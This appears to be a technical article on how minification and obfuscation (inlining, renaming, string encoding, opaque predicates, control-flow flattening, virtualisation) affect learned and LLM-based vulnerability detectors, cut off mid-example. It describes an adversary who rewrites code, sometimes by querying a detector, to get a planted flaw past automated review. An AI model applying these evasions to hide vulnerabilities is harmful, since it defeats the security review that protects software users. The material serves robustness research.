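# Code Obfuscation and Minification Against Learned Vulnerability Detectors

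## What does a learned vulnerability detector read?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker reach data or systems that should be closed to them. A learned vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a piece of code contains such a mistake. Researchers collect functions with and without known flaws, label them, and train the model to tell them apart. Static analysers, an older kind of tool for the same job, match code against patterns that security experts wrote by hand. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) object in *LineVul* that these patterns take a long time to write and cover only particular kinds of flaw. A learned detector instead gets its patterns from examples, without anyone specifying them.

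Developers often minify or obfuscate JavaScript before delivering it to users. Minifiers shrink the code by removing whitespace and comments and shortening names, while obfuscators rewrite it to make it hard for people to understand. Both aim to preserve the program's behaviour, so a flaw in the original normally survives, but a detector trained on ordinary source code may no longer report it. A common claim is that detectors that take a graph of the program as input handle these changes better than detectors that take its text. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on this, probably in part because of differences in what each detector takes as input.

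### A short program with a flaw

The JavaScript below answers a web request. `req` is the request, `res` is the response, and `fs` is the standard module for working with files.

```js
// file name that the user asked for
function getName(req) { return req.query.name; }

function handler(req, res) {
  const name = getName(req);
  if (!name) {
    return res.end();
  }
  const path = "data/" + name;
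  res.end(fs.readFileSync(path));
}
```

The helper `getName` takes a file name from the request. The handler returns early if the name is empty, and otherwise reads that file from the `data` folder and sends it back. The handler has a textbook path traversal flaw. Two dots in a path stand for the parent folder, so a user who asks for `../config.json` receives a file from outside `data`.

*Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014) describes such flaws using sources, sinks and sanitisers. A source is where untrusted input enters the program, here `req.query.name`. A sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if the input reaches it unchecked, here `fs.readFileSync`. A sanitiser is a check or cleaning step between the two that makes the input harmless. The example checks only whether `name` is empty, so the dots still get through.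 A safe version would work out the full path and refuse anything outside `data`.

### Tokens, trees and graphs

The simplest way to feed this program to a model is as a sequence of tokens: keywords, names, literals, operators and brackets. Without the comment and whitespace, there are 64 tokens, 14 in the helper and 50 in the handler. Language models usually split long names into smaller pieces, so their counts are higher. The sequence contains everything needed to find the flaw, including the informative names `path` and `readFileSync`. But a model has to work out from the order of the tokens which uses of `name` refer to the same variable, and that the `return` in the middle stops the code after it from running, because the sequence doesn't mark either.

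A parser turns the same text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the program's grammatical structure. Inner nodes stand for constructs such as a function, a call or an addition, and the leaves hold names and constants. The example's tree has about 47 nodes in the format that many JavaScript parsers produce. The parser drops comments, layout and most punctuation but keeps the programmer's names on the leaves. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the tree alone does not explicitly show the order of execution or how data moves.

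A control-flow graph (CFG) represents the order of execution. Its nodes are statements and conditions, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second can execute directly after the first. The handler has five nodes, plus an entry and an exit, joined by seven edges. Merging the statements that always run together leaves three blocks: one fetches and tests `name`, one returns early, and one reads the file. Two paths lead from entry to exit, and only the one through the false branch of the `if` reaches the sink.

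Data flow is the path of a value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. The dangerous path here takes three steps:

`req.query.name` → `name` → `path` → `fs.readFileSync(path)`

The first step crosses from the helper into the handler, but many learned detectors read one function at a time. A detector given only `handler` receives the call `getName(req)` but not the source, `req.query.name`. The main clue left is the helper's name.

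Yamaguchi and colleagues joined these views into a code property graph (CPG). The join works because every statement and every condition has a node in the AST, in the CFG and in a program dependence graph, which records data dependence and also which conditions govern which statements. So the CPG keeps the nodes of the tree and lays the other edges over them. Formally it is a property graph $G = (V, E, \lambda, \mu)$, where

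$$V = V_{AST}, \qquad E = E_{AST} \cup E_{CFG} \cup E_{PDG},$$

$\lambda$ gives each edge a label, and $\mu$ attaches properties such as a piece of code or a variable name. Two nodes can share several edges. In the example, a control-flow edge connects the statement that builds `path` to the statement that reads the file, because the second runs directly after the first. A data-dependence edge labeled `path` also connects them.

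An analyst can then search the graph for the flaw. Yamaguchi and colleagues look for a chain of data-dependence edges from a source to a sink. Each edge must have a control-flow route on which no statement overwrites the variable and no sanitiser intervenes. The example matches this pattern if the analyst has defined sanitisers carefully. If the analyst counted any test of `name` as a sanitiser, the search would miss the flaw, because `if (!name)` is on the route.

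The case for combining the views comes from 88 vulnerabilities that the Linux kernel project had to fix in 2012, which Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted into 12 types. According to Zhou, Liu and colleagues in *Devign*, the syntax tree alone could describe only insecure arguments, adding control flow covered resource leaks and some uses of freed memory, and the three views together covered every type except race conditions and design errors. Searches of the combined graph also found 18 previously unreported flaws in the kernel. These results are evidence of what a graph can express when an expert writes the query, but they do not establish that a model trained on such graphs will learn the same patterns.

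Joern, the open-source tool that grew out of this work, now handles JavaScript as well as C. Its documentation, *Code Property Graph*, requires each method node to have at least a name and a signature, and each local variable node to have at least a name and a type. The graph therefore contains both structure and text, and a detector can use either or both.

### Families of detector

The detectors from before 2025 described here are history by now. They matter mostly because robustness experiments keep using them as test subjects.

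The crudest input is a list of code metrics. *Vulnerable JavaScript functions detection using stacking of convolutional neural networks* uses metrics such as lines of code, comment density, nesting depth, number of parameters and cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of independent routes through a function), along with how often each function has changed and how many people have changed it. Our handler has two parameters, one level of nesting and a cyclomatic complexity of two. These numbers contain no information about files or paths, so such a model can only learn correlations, for instance that long and tangled functions contain more mistakes. Such correlations can be useful. The same paper reports that in 2019 Ferenc and colleagues used static metrics to reach an F1 score (a combined measure, defined below) of 0.7 on JavaScript functions.

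Token-based detectors read code as a sequence of tokens. One example is VUDENC, a Python detector that Wartschinski and colleagues published in 2022 and that *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (2025) cites. Another is LineVul, by Fu and Tantithamthavorn, which first splits names into common fragments, so that `unPremulSkImageToPremul` becomes eight pieces, including `Image` and `To`. It passes the fragments and their positions to CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on 20 gigabytes of code and then trained further on labelled C and C++ functions. The model's 12 layers of self-attention let each fragment use information from every other fragment in the function, and a final layer classifies the function as vulnerable or clean. To pick out a line, LineVul adds up the attention each fragment receives, splits the function at its newlines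 and ranks the resulting lines, so the layout of the source directly affects the output.

Graph-based detectors differ a good deal in what they take from the program. Devign, from 2019, builds one graph per C function from the syntax tree, control flow and data flow, and adds edges linking neighbouring tokens in source order. Each node starts with an encoding of its type and source text. A graph neural network, a model in which nodes repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours, then produces a single prediction from the graph. ReVeal also runs such a network, over code property graphs. It adds artificial examples of the rare vulnerable class and a training objective that pushes vulnerable and safe functions apart in the model's internal space.

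IVDetect works on the program dependence graph and describes each statement by five features: the fragments of its text, the names and types of its variables, its syntax subtree, its data context, and its control context. At least the first two come directly from the programmer's wording. To explain a prediction, IVDetect searches for the smallest part of the graph that still yields the same prediction.

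In *A Hybrid Graph Neural Network Approach for Detecting PHP Vulnerabilities*, Rabheru, Hanif and Maffeis (2020) present DeepTective, which runs the tokens of a PHP function through a recurrent network and its control-flow graph through a graph network, then combines the results. They strip comments and spaces on the ground that these do not affect whether a flaw is present. They also replace the first ten variables in a function with the placeholders `VAR0` to `VAR9`, and all later ones with `VAR`. They keep the names of certain PHP functions, such as `query` and `exec`, because these tend to be sinks or sanitisers. The design limits the token input to the last 200 tokens of each function, and the control-flow graph to one line of code per node.

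*Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes VulGNN, a current example that reads code property graphs from Joern. By default, each node is given a sequence of eight tokens from a tokeniser made for a code language model, though a variant replaces the tokens with one of 44 node types. The model applies six layers of message passing, averages over all nodes, and outputs a yes or no on whether the code is vulnerable. It has 1.1 million parameters. The language models it is compared with have 60 to 220 million, which is still tiny by current standards.

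Devign, IVDetect and VulGNN in its default form take names or other source text as input along with graph edges, so the usual contrast between text-based and structure-based detectors is too simple. If one of them fails on renamed code, the failure may be unrelated to its graph.

Large language models are the remaining family. People use them to detect vulnerabilities, but they are not learned vulnerability detectors in the narrow sense, since a general model was not trained specifically on functions labeled vulnerable or safe. A language model used alone receives the source text and a question. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Ni, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT this way, with one to six worked examples from the same project. ChatGPT found about one flaw in eight. It was an early model with a window of 4,096 tokens, so this result is weak evidence of what current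 models can do.

Recent systems also give the language model tools, including the code property graph. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), a specially trained model writes Joern queries that extract the part of the program relevant to a suspected flaw. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that vulnerability patterns are too diverse for one query-writing model to cover, so it starts from a suspicious location and expands the slice along that location's data flow before any reasoning begins. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) lets a language model call graph analyses as functions. In *Antiproof* (2026), language models write graph queries and refine them using their false alarms and misses. The queries run over a whole repository, and the system then tries to prove each candidate flaw exploitable. These systems read text that a graph tool has selected, so a transformation can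 mislead the model, the tool, or both.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and a detector raises 120 alarms, of which 80 are right. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that it reports, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

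$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here that gives 0.73. F1 is high only if precision and recall both are, since the harmonic mean stays close to the lower value.

Suppose somebody then minifies all 1,000 functions, and the same detector finds only 60 of the 100 flaws. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60, an absolute drop of 20 percentage points and a relative drop of 25%, because 0.20 is a quarter of 0.80. A weaker detector that fell from 0.40 to 0.20 would have the same absolute drop but a relative drop of 50%. Recall that starts low can't fall by many points, so absolute drops tend to make weak detectors look more robust than they are. It therefore helps to read both figures alongside the starting recall.

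The same ambiguity affects claimed improvements. Farmer and colleagues report that VulGNN scored about 6% higher than its best rival on projects that were absent from training. VulGNN's F1 score was 18.17 out of 100 and the rival's was 17.21, a difference of less than one point, and they did not test whether it was statistically significant.

Accuracy, the share of functions a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure of vulnerability detectors because vulnerable functions are rare. The JavaScript metrics paper reports accuracies of 93.5% and 91.2% for its two best deep models on a set of 12,125 functions, of which 1,496 are vulnerable. Labeling every function safe would score 87.7% on that set without detecting any of the vulnerable ones.

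Baseline scores vary greatly with the dataset. Fu and Tantithamthavorn report an F1 of 0.91 for LineVul on a collection of 188,636 functions. Ni and colleagues retrained LineVul on MegaVul, a newer collection with 391,401 functions, and measured an F1 of 0.195. Its precision was 0.117, so a user would check eight or nine alarms for every real flaw. Ni and colleagues also fault the older collection for incomplete and wrongly merged functions, which makes the 0.91 hard to trust. The table gives F1 scores from Farmer and colleagues, on a scale of 100, for two graph-based detectors and two language models that read tokens. They measured only the VulGNN scores themselves and took the others from the paper that introduced the dataset, DiverseVul, which used the same split of the data.

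| Detector | Input | Test functions from familiar projects | Test functions from unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | graph | 29.76 | 8.67 |
| VulGNN | graph | 40.35 | 18.17 |
| CodeBERT, tuned | tokens | 41.72 | 14.74 |
| CodeT5 Small, tuned | tokens | 48.28 | 17.21 |

All four models lose more than half their score when tested on code from projects absent from their training data, even when that code has not been minified or obfuscated. The losses suggest that the models learn a lot about project-specific coding patterns. A transformation that removes those patterns could therefore lower their scores even if the flaw remains easy to see.

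### Who transforms code, and when a test is fair

Most transformed code comes from people with no interest in detectors. Web developers use build tools to strip and compress their JavaScript so that pages load faster. Software vendors obfuscate what they ship to make it harder for competitors and customers to copy. A security team that has to examine such a program may have only the shipped version.

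An adversary instead wants to get a flaw past review. The adversary could be a contributor to a shared package, or a supplier who wants a way back into a customer's system. Attackers have long obfuscated malware, and the JavaScript metrics paper notes that they commonly do so to evade detection. A planted vulnerability is harder to notice than malware. Our handler does nothing harmful until someone sends it a name with dots in it, so a reviewer who runs it on ordinary requests would notice nothing wrong.

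The adversary considered here can rewrite the code before review but cannot alter the detector or its training data. How much the adversary knows about the detector makes a large difference. Running a standard obfuscator once applies the same change whatever the detector is, but an adversary who can query the detector may try many rewrites and keep the one it handles worst. Experiments with a fixed transformation estimate how well a detector handles routinely obfuscated code, while experiments that search for damaging rewrites estimate something closer to the worst case. A detector may do well in one kind of experiment and badly in the other.

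In either setting, a missed flaw counts against the detector only if the transformed program still behaves as it did and still has the flaw. Suppose a tool renamed `query` in `req.query.name`. The web framework defines that name, so nothing would exist under the new one, and the helper would crash on every request before the handler reached the file. A detector that classified the result as safe would be correct, but an experimenter who kept the old label would record a miss. The safe functions in a test set need the same check, because if a rewrite introduces a flaw, a correct alarm will be recorded as a false one.

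A rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour usually preserves its vulnerabilities too, because a flaw such as path traversal is part of that behaviour. But C leaves the effect of a buffer overflow undefined, so a tool can preserve all of a program's defined behaviour and still change or remove the overflow. A rewrite can also move the dangerous statement into another function, and if the dataset labels each function separately, the label has to move with it.

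In the example, three requests check most of the important behavior. Before and after the transformation, an ordinary file name should return the same file, an empty name should return an empty response, and `../config.json` should return the file from outside `data`. These tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, so a careful experimenter also prefers transformations that the rules of the language guarantee will preserve the program's behavior.

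## What do whitespace removal, inlining, uglifying and full obfuscation change in a program?

All four transformations leave the path traversal flaw in the running example in place, but they alter different parts of a detector's input. Whitespace removal changes only the layout. Inlining moves code from one function into another, uglifying shortens names and compacts statements, and full obfuscation can replace almost everything a reader would recognise. Comparing them requires the tokens, AST, CFG and data flow, plus a call graph, which has a node for each function and an edge wherever one function can call another. In the original example, `handler` has edges to `getName`, `res.end` and `fs.readFileSync`.

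### Whitespace removal

```js
function getName(req){return req.query.name;}function handler(req,res){const name=getName(req);if(!name){return res.end();}const path="data/"+name;res.end(fs.readFileSync(path));}
```

The program shrinks from 252 characters on 11 lines to 179 characters on one. The only spaces left are those that separate two words, as in `const name`. The comment is also gone because tools usually strip comments in the same step.

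Removing whitespace leaves the same 64 tokens in the same order, so a parser builds the same 47-node tree. Analysis tools derive the CFG, the call graph and the data flow from that tree, so these don't change either. But parsers usually store a line and column with each node, and every node is now on line 1. Language model tokenisers also often turn spaces and newlines into tokens, so models that use them receive a different sequence.

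A tool can't delete every newline in JavaScript, because programmers may omit the semicolon at the end of a line, and the newline may then be all that separates two statements. Minifiers therefore parse the file into a syntax tree and print the tree in compact form, with semicolons where the code needs them. They also drop any semicolon directly before a closing brace, which would bring the example down to 61 tokens. In Python, indentation marks where a block begins and ends, so a tool can remove only some of the whitespace.

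### Function inlining

Inlining replaces a call with the body of the function that it calls. Here `getName(req)` becomes `req.query.name`:

```js
function handler(req, res) {
  const name = req.query.name;
  if (!name) {
    return res.end();
  }
  const path = "data/" + name;
  res.end(fs.readFileSync(path));
}
```

Nothing else in the example calls `getName`, so the tool can delete it. The program shrinks from 64 tokens to 51 and from 47 tree nodes to 39, although the handler itself grows by one token and two nodes. The handler's CFG keeps the same five nodes and two paths. The CFG for `getName` disappears, and so does the call graph's edge from `handler` to `getName`.

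After inlining, the user's input still takes the same path to the sink, but within one function. A detector that reads one function at a time previously received the sink without the source. Now it receives both, so inlining probably makes this flaw easier to detect. Inlining could also make detection harder if a tool merges a dozen helpers into one function, because they may put a lot of unrelated code between source and sink, and one of the two may then fall outside a model's fixed input length.

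An inliner also has to preserve how often the program evaluates each expression. Suppose `double(x)` returns `x + x`. Replacing `double(next())` with `next() + next()` would call `next` twice, so a correct inliner first stores the result of `next()` in a variable. Helpers with an early `return` need more rewriting, because a `return` pasted into the caller would end the caller. If five functions call a flawed helper, inlining it everywhere copies the flaw into all five, and the helper's vulnerability label then applies to each of them.

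### Uglifying

Terser and UglifyJS are open-source JavaScript minifiers. Both rename variables and both contain a compressor that rewrites code into shorter forms. This is a hand-worked version of the example, using only kinds of rewrite that both tools enable by default:

```js
function getName(n){return n.query.name}function handler(n,e){const t=getName(n);if(!t)return e.end();e.end(fs.readFileSync("data/"+t))}
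```

It has 136 characters, 55 tokens and 42 tree nodes. The parameters `req` and `res` have become `n` and `e`, and the variable `name` has become `t`. The program used the variable `path` only once, so the compressor removed it and put its value directly into the call. This removes one step from the data flow and one node from the handler's CFG, which now has four nodes and the same two routes through it.

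Several informative names survive. The tools don't rename `query`, `end`, `readFileSync` or `fs` because other code defines them. The string `"data/"` stays because it is part of the path. `getName` and `handler` stay because they are at the top level of the file, where a different script might call them. Terser's *Options* and the UglifyJS documentation both list renaming top-level names as off by default.

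The same caution limits inlining. Both tools inline small functions by default, but not top-level ones, as an example in the UglifyJS documentation shows. The call `add(1 + 2, 3 + 4)` becomes `add(3,7)`, and the function `add` stays. With the `toplevel` option on, the program becomes `console.log(3+7)`. With that option, the tools could also inline `getName`, and they would delete unused top-level functions. Nothing in our two-function snippet uses `handler`, so they would delete it, and an experimenter who minified isolated functions this way could end up with empty files. In a complete application, other code would register `handler` with the web framework, so the tools would keep it.

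Other default rewrites change the tree more. The compressors join simple statements with commas, so `a(); b();` becomes `a(),b()`. They can also turn `if(ok)save();else warn();` into the conditional expression `ok?save():warn()`. The program still branches at the same point, but a graph with one node per statement would have one node instead of three. In our handler, the early return keeps this rewrite from shortening the code. A conditional expression with the same return value, `return t?void e.end(fs.readFileSync("data/"+t)):e.end()`, is one character longer than the `if`.

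UglifyJS also merges variables by default, so one name can hold unrelated values at different times. For example, it could write `n=getName(n)`, after which `n` holds the file name instead of the request. A model that treats every `n` as the same value may miss this change, though an analysis that tracks each assignment can follow it easily.

Papers often say only that code "went through UglifyJS", without giving the settings. The tool's `minify()` function compresses and renames by default, but its command line does neither unless the user enables them. "Uglified" can therefore mean anything from whitespace removal alone to whitespace removal with compression and renaming.

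### Full obfuscation

Researchers distinguish minification from obfuscation in different ways. *Anything to Hide?* (Skolka, Staicu and Pradel, 2019) goes by the purpose of the change. *Optimizing Away JavaScript Obfuscation* (Herrera, 2020) does not count minification as obfuscation, and notes that existing tools can trivially undo most of it by restoring whitespace. But *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) includes the minifiers UglifyJS and Terser among the 12 obfuscation tools it compares. Published results for "obfuscated" code may therefore include code that was only minified.

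Full obfuscators combine several techniques. JavaScript Obfuscator's *Project Documentation* describes a typical sequence in which the tool parses the source into an AST, optionally adds dead code, and then optionally flattens the control flow. Such tools also rename variables, often to meaningless strings like `_0x62ab7d` that are no shorter than the originals.

String encoding replaces readable text with something the program decodes as it runs. Applied to the last two statements of the handler, it might give:

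```js
const S = ["ZGF0YS8=", "cmVhZEZpbGVTeW5j"];
const s = i => atob(S[i]);

// inside the handler
const path = s(0) + name;
res.end(fs[s(1)](path));
```

The array holds `data/` and `readFileSync` in Base64, a standard encoding that `atob` reverses. In JavaScript, `fs.readFileSync` and `fs["readFileSync"]` are equivalent, so an obfuscator can turn a property name into a string and then encode it. The handler's CFG keeps its shape, and the user's input still reaches the same sink, though the sink's name no longer appears in the text. The call graph gains calls to the decoder, and a static tool can no longer tell which function of `fs` the program calls unless it evaluates `s(1)`.

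Some encodings are much weaker than this. Zhou and colleagues show `console.log` written as `console['\x6c\x6f\x67']`. A parser decodes such escapes as it reads the file, so the tree still contains the string `log`. Herrera describes string splitting, in which malware contains `'und' + 'efin' + 'ed'` in place of `'undefined'`. A tool can undo this by constant folding, which means computing any operation whose inputs are already known.

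Dead code is code that never runs, or whose result nothing uses. If it stands behind a condition that is plainly false, even a minifier removes it. Obfuscators therefore guard it with an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome is fixed but hard to see:

```js
const k = path.length;
if (k * (k + 1) % 2 === 0) {
  res.end(fs.readFileSync(path));
} else {
  res.end("busy");
}
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is always even and the program never produces `busy`. A tool that cannot infer this has to treat both branches as possible. The CFG then gains a path that no execution takes. Any calls in the dead branch also add false edges to the call graph, and any assignments there add false edges to the data flow.

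Control-flow flattening hides the order in which a function's blocks run. It puts the handler's three blocks (the test of `name`, the early return and the file read) into separate cases inside one loop, and adds a variable that determines which case runs next.

```js
function handler(req, res) {
  let state = 1, name, path;
  while (true) {
    switch (state) {
      case 3:
        path = "data/" + name;
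        res.end(fs.readFileSync(path));
        return;
      case 1:
        name = getName(req);
        state = name ? 3 : 2;
        break;
      case 2:
        return res.end();
    }
  }
}
```

The graph of blocks changes as follows, where the dispatcher is the `switch`:

```text
Before:  entry      -> A
         A          -> B            if name is empty
         A          -> C            otherwise
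         B          -> exit
         C          -> exit

After:   entry      -> set state to 1 -> dispatcher
         dispatcher -> A            if state is 1
         dispatcher -> B            if state is 2
         dispatcher -> C            if state is 3
         A          -> dispatcher   with state now 2 or 3
         B          -> exit
         C          -> exit
```

In the original graph, every route to C passes through A. The flattened graph adds a route from the entry through the dispatcher straight to C, which would read the file before fetching its name. The program never takes that route, because `state` starts at 1, but an analysis that doesn't track the value of `state` can't rule it out. The data flow from `name` to `path` to the sink is still there. The test of `name` used to lead directly to block C. It now sets a number that later selects the block, so part of the control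 flow has become data flow. Cyclomatic complexity rises from two to six if we count the loop, the three cases and the conditional expression.

Virtualisation goes further still. The obfuscator translates a function into instructions for an invented machine, stores them as a list of numbers, and adds an interpreter that carries them out. The handler might shrink to this:

```js
function handler(req, res) { return run(program7, [req, res]); }
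```

Here `program7` is the list and `run` is the interpreter, a loop that takes the next number, looks up the operation it represents and performs it. Different numbers might represent "read a property", "add two values" or "call a function". The AST and CFG now describe the interpreter, which looks much the same whatever the original function did, while the handler's logic is in the numbers. Values pass through the interpreter's internal storage, so a static tool would have to model the interpreter's custom instructions before it could connect the user's input to the file read. JavaScript Obfuscator offers virtualisation in its Pro product.

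The table sums up the effects on the running example. The virtualisation entries describe what a static tool can extract from the new program.

| Transformation | Text and tokens | AST | CFG | Call graph | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace removal | layout and comments go, tokens stay | same nodes | same | same | same |
| Function inlining | helper's text replaces the call | helper's subtree goes, handler's grows slightly | handler's stays the same | edge to `getName` goes | same path, now in one function |
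| Uglifying | shorter local names, fewer tokens | fewer nodes, some rewritten | one node fewer, same routes | same by default | one step shorter |
| String encoding | strings and property names become unreadable | bracket access and a decoder appear | same in the handler | decoder calls appear, some targets become unclear | same path, sink has no readable name |
| Dead code behind an opaque predicate | extra code | extra subtrees | extra route that never runs | possible false edges | possible false edges |
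| Control-flow flattening | blocks change order, `state` appears | a loop and a `switch` surround the blocks | all blocks connect through the dispatcher | same | true path stays, impossible ones appear |
| Virtualisation | numbers and an interpreter | interpreter's tree | interpreter's loop | calls go through the interpreter | values pass through the interpreter's storage |

### Layout, data flow and control flow

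*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 19 techniques into three classes. Layout obfuscation changes names, comments, formatting and the choice of language constructs. Data-flow obfuscation changes how a program represents and accesses its values, for example by encoding strings, replacing a number with a calculation, or packing several variables into one array. Control-flow obfuscation covers opaque predicates, flattening and virtualisation.

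They rate the techniques by three criteria from earlier work by Collberg and colleagues. Potency is how much a transformation changes the complexity of the program. Resilience is how well it resists reverse engineering, from "trivial", which a simple tool can undo, up to "one-way", where the transformed program no longer contains the information needed to restore the original. Cost is the overhead it adds. Some of their ratings:

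| Class | Technique | Potency | Resilience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | give variables meaningless names | medium | one-way | free |
| Layout | delete comments | high | one-way | free |
| Layout | remove formatting | low | one-way | free |
| Layout | turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | low | trivial | free |
| Data flow | pack separate variables into an array | low | strong | free |
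| Data flow | encode strings | depends | depends | depends |
| Control flow | opaque predicates, flattening, virtualisation | depends | depends | depends |

The rating for formatting and Herrera's remark that undoing most minification is trivial are both right. Nobody can recover the programmer's original line breaks from the minified file, but any formatter can produce a readable layout in a second. A detector that only needs the same layout in training and in use can run a formatter first, so losing the original layout hardly matters. Names are harder to recover, because a formatter can't restore `path` from `t`.

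The ratings also don't predict which representations change. Li and colleagues classify replacing a loop with a recursive function as a layout technique, and say that layout techniques don't change control flow. But a recursive function calls itself, so this rewrite adds an edge to the call graph and removes a loop from the control-flow graph. Uglifying doesn't fit in one class, because its renaming belongs to layout but its removal of variables slightly changes the data flow. The 19 techniques don't include function inlining.

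An obfuscation's resilience depends on the deobfuscation tools available at the time. Herrera built a deobfuscator that repeats constant folding, removal of dead branches, inlining and string decoding until nothing changes. It reduced one malware sample from 475 lines to 12, inlining all 14 functions and eliminating 211 of 214 variables. The average effect across 28,285 samples was much smaller, with mean cyclomatic complexity falling from 10.58 to 8.68. The tool could decode only encodings built into JavaScript, not custom ones. The newer tool of Zhou and colleagues also runs selected pieces of code in a sandbox to obtain values that are hard to compute from the text. On a benchmark of combined obfuscations, it cut Halstead length, a count of operators and operands, by 88%.

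### Does the program still behave the same?

A semantics-preserving transformation leaves behaviour unchanged by definition, but a tool that attempts one may still change it. Minifiers keep certain rewrites off by default because of this risk. One option turns `2 * x * 3` into `6 * x`, which may give imprecise results, according to Terser's documentation. Another replaces `!(a <= b)` with `a > b`, which changes the result from true to false if `a` is JavaScript's special value "not a number". The UglifyJS documentation warns that renaming properties will probably break the user's code.

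Default settings can break code as well. Skolka and colleagues put ten popular JavaScript libraries through 46 tool configurations, leaving out one minifier that didn't work in their test environment, and then ran the libraries' own test suites, with more than 26,000 tests in total. About 70% of the minified versions passed every test, as did fewer than half of the obfuscated ones. Some failures came from bugs in the tools. For example, one obfuscator sometimes applied its string encoding to an undefined value, which caused an exception.

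Other failures came from unusual features of JavaScript. A program can read the name of the function that constructed an object, and one library's tests did so. Some configurations of UglifyJS had shortened that name, so the test failed. The renaming would be harmless in most programs, but the name was part of this library's behaviour. These experiments are from 2019, and the tools have changed since.

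Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) report newer figures for one obfuscator in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*. They ran 40 real JavaScript applications, each with a known vulnerability and a working exploit, through version 5.9.0 of JavaScript Obfuscator in its built-in medium configuration. The original programs passed all 10,062 of their tests. The obfuscated ones passed 88.46% and failed about 1,160. After obfuscation, 37 of the 40 exploits still worked.

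The 88.46% doesn't contradict the lower figures from Skolka and colleagues. A library that fails one test out of a thousand counts as incorrect in their experiment, but would lower the pass rate of Tian and colleagues by very little. The reverse also happens, where one mistake makes hundreds of tests fail. That is what happened in satori, a library whose code contained an expression of the form `0 && (...)`. JavaScript never evaluates the part after `0 &&`, because zero counts as false. The obfuscator moved an assignment from inside the parentheses to a place before the expression. In simplified form:

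```js
// before: the object is never built
0 && use({ part: Fragment });

// after: the assignment runs and fails
const o = {};
o["part"] = Fragment;
0 && use(o);
```

Nothing had defined `Fragment`, so the program stopped with an error and 264 tests that depended on this code failed, more than a fifth of all the failures.

The second case occurred in an application called whistle. After matching a regular expression, JavaScript stores the captured text in shared properties such as `RegExp.$1`, which older code sometimes reads. The obfuscator's string decoder ran its own regular-expression check, which overwrote these properties before whistle had read them and changed the results of four tests. JavaScript Obfuscator's changelog records an earlier fix for a very similar problem, where a decoding helper changed `RegExp.$1`. Added code can therefore alter behaviour even if it doesn't touch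 any of the program's own variables.

The three exploits that stopped working did so because the programs broke. Two programs failed while loading and one ran out of time, so the exploit never reached the vulnerable code. Obfuscation didn't repair the flaw in any of them. Tian and colleagues also measured how many fewer flaws coding agents found in the obfuscated programs. Up to three of the flaws each agent no longer found could be in these broken programs.

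Tian and colleagues also ran the original and obfuscated programs on 20,000 inputs, 500 per program, derived from regression tests and from the way callers use each package. They report a disagreement rate of 91.70%. This is hard to reconcile with the obfuscated programs passing 88% of their tests and still running 37 of 40 exploits, especially as some of the inputs came from tests. The comparison may have counted differences that tests ignore, such as changed function names or error messages. This is a guess, because Tian and colleagues do not say, where they report the rate, what counted as a disagreement. Until that is clear, the 91.70% shouldn't serve as an estimate of how much behaviour obfuscation breaks. The test and exploit results are more informative because we know what they count.

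Checking that a program still behaves the same takes more work when a language model does the rewriting. Li and colleagues used one to apply their 19 techniques to Solidity, C, C++ and Python code. A conventional obfuscator applies the same rule each time, so correcting a faulty rule corrects every place it affects. But a model can make a different mistake in every program, so an experimenter has to check each output separately.

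Obfuscation also makes programs slower and larger. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the tests took 214 seconds before obfuscation and 526 seconds after, 2.46 times as long. The average program grew from 4.35 to 11.43 MiB, 2.63 times its original size. Decoding strings and passing through dispatchers take time, and larger files take longer to load and parse. The time ratio is approximate because programs that crash early finish their tests sooner and programs that hang take longer.

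Other sources report smaller slowdowns. Skolka and colleagues found that obfuscation increased average run time by 16% to 37% for at least four of their ten libraries, while minification either sped code up or made no noticeable difference. The README of JavaScript Obfuscator gives a slowdown of 15% to 80%, depending on the options, and its *Options Reference* says flattening can make code up to 1.5 times slower. The figures come from different programs, options and tool versions, and test suites probably spend an unusually large share of their time loading code, so the 2.46 figure doesn't apply to obfuscation in general.

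## Why do detectors that rely on surface features lose accuracy?

A learned detector picks up whatever separates vulnerable from safe code in its training examples, which can be wording or length rather than the flaw itself. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier scores high when its only input is how often each word occurs in a function. Without word order, the classifier can't follow a value from a source to a sink.

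In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) repaired vulnerable C and C++ functions, for example by enlarging a buffer to fit its data. On average, five detectors, two of them token-based, still predicted "vulnerable" after about 84% of the repairs. Those predictions presumably depended on properties that the repairs didn't change. A transformation that changes these properties can flip the prediction without removing the flaw.

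### Line counts and comments

Removing whitespace reduces the running example from eleven lines to one and its comment density from one line in eleven to zero. Its cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth stay the same because they depend on the program's structure. A metric-based detector therefore receives a function with branches and calls but almost no length, a combination that was probably rare in its training data.

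How much this matters depends on the weights the model has learned. Suppose a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, has learned the following (the weights are invented):

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2 + 0.05 \cdot \text{lines} + 0.2 \cdot \text{complexity}$$

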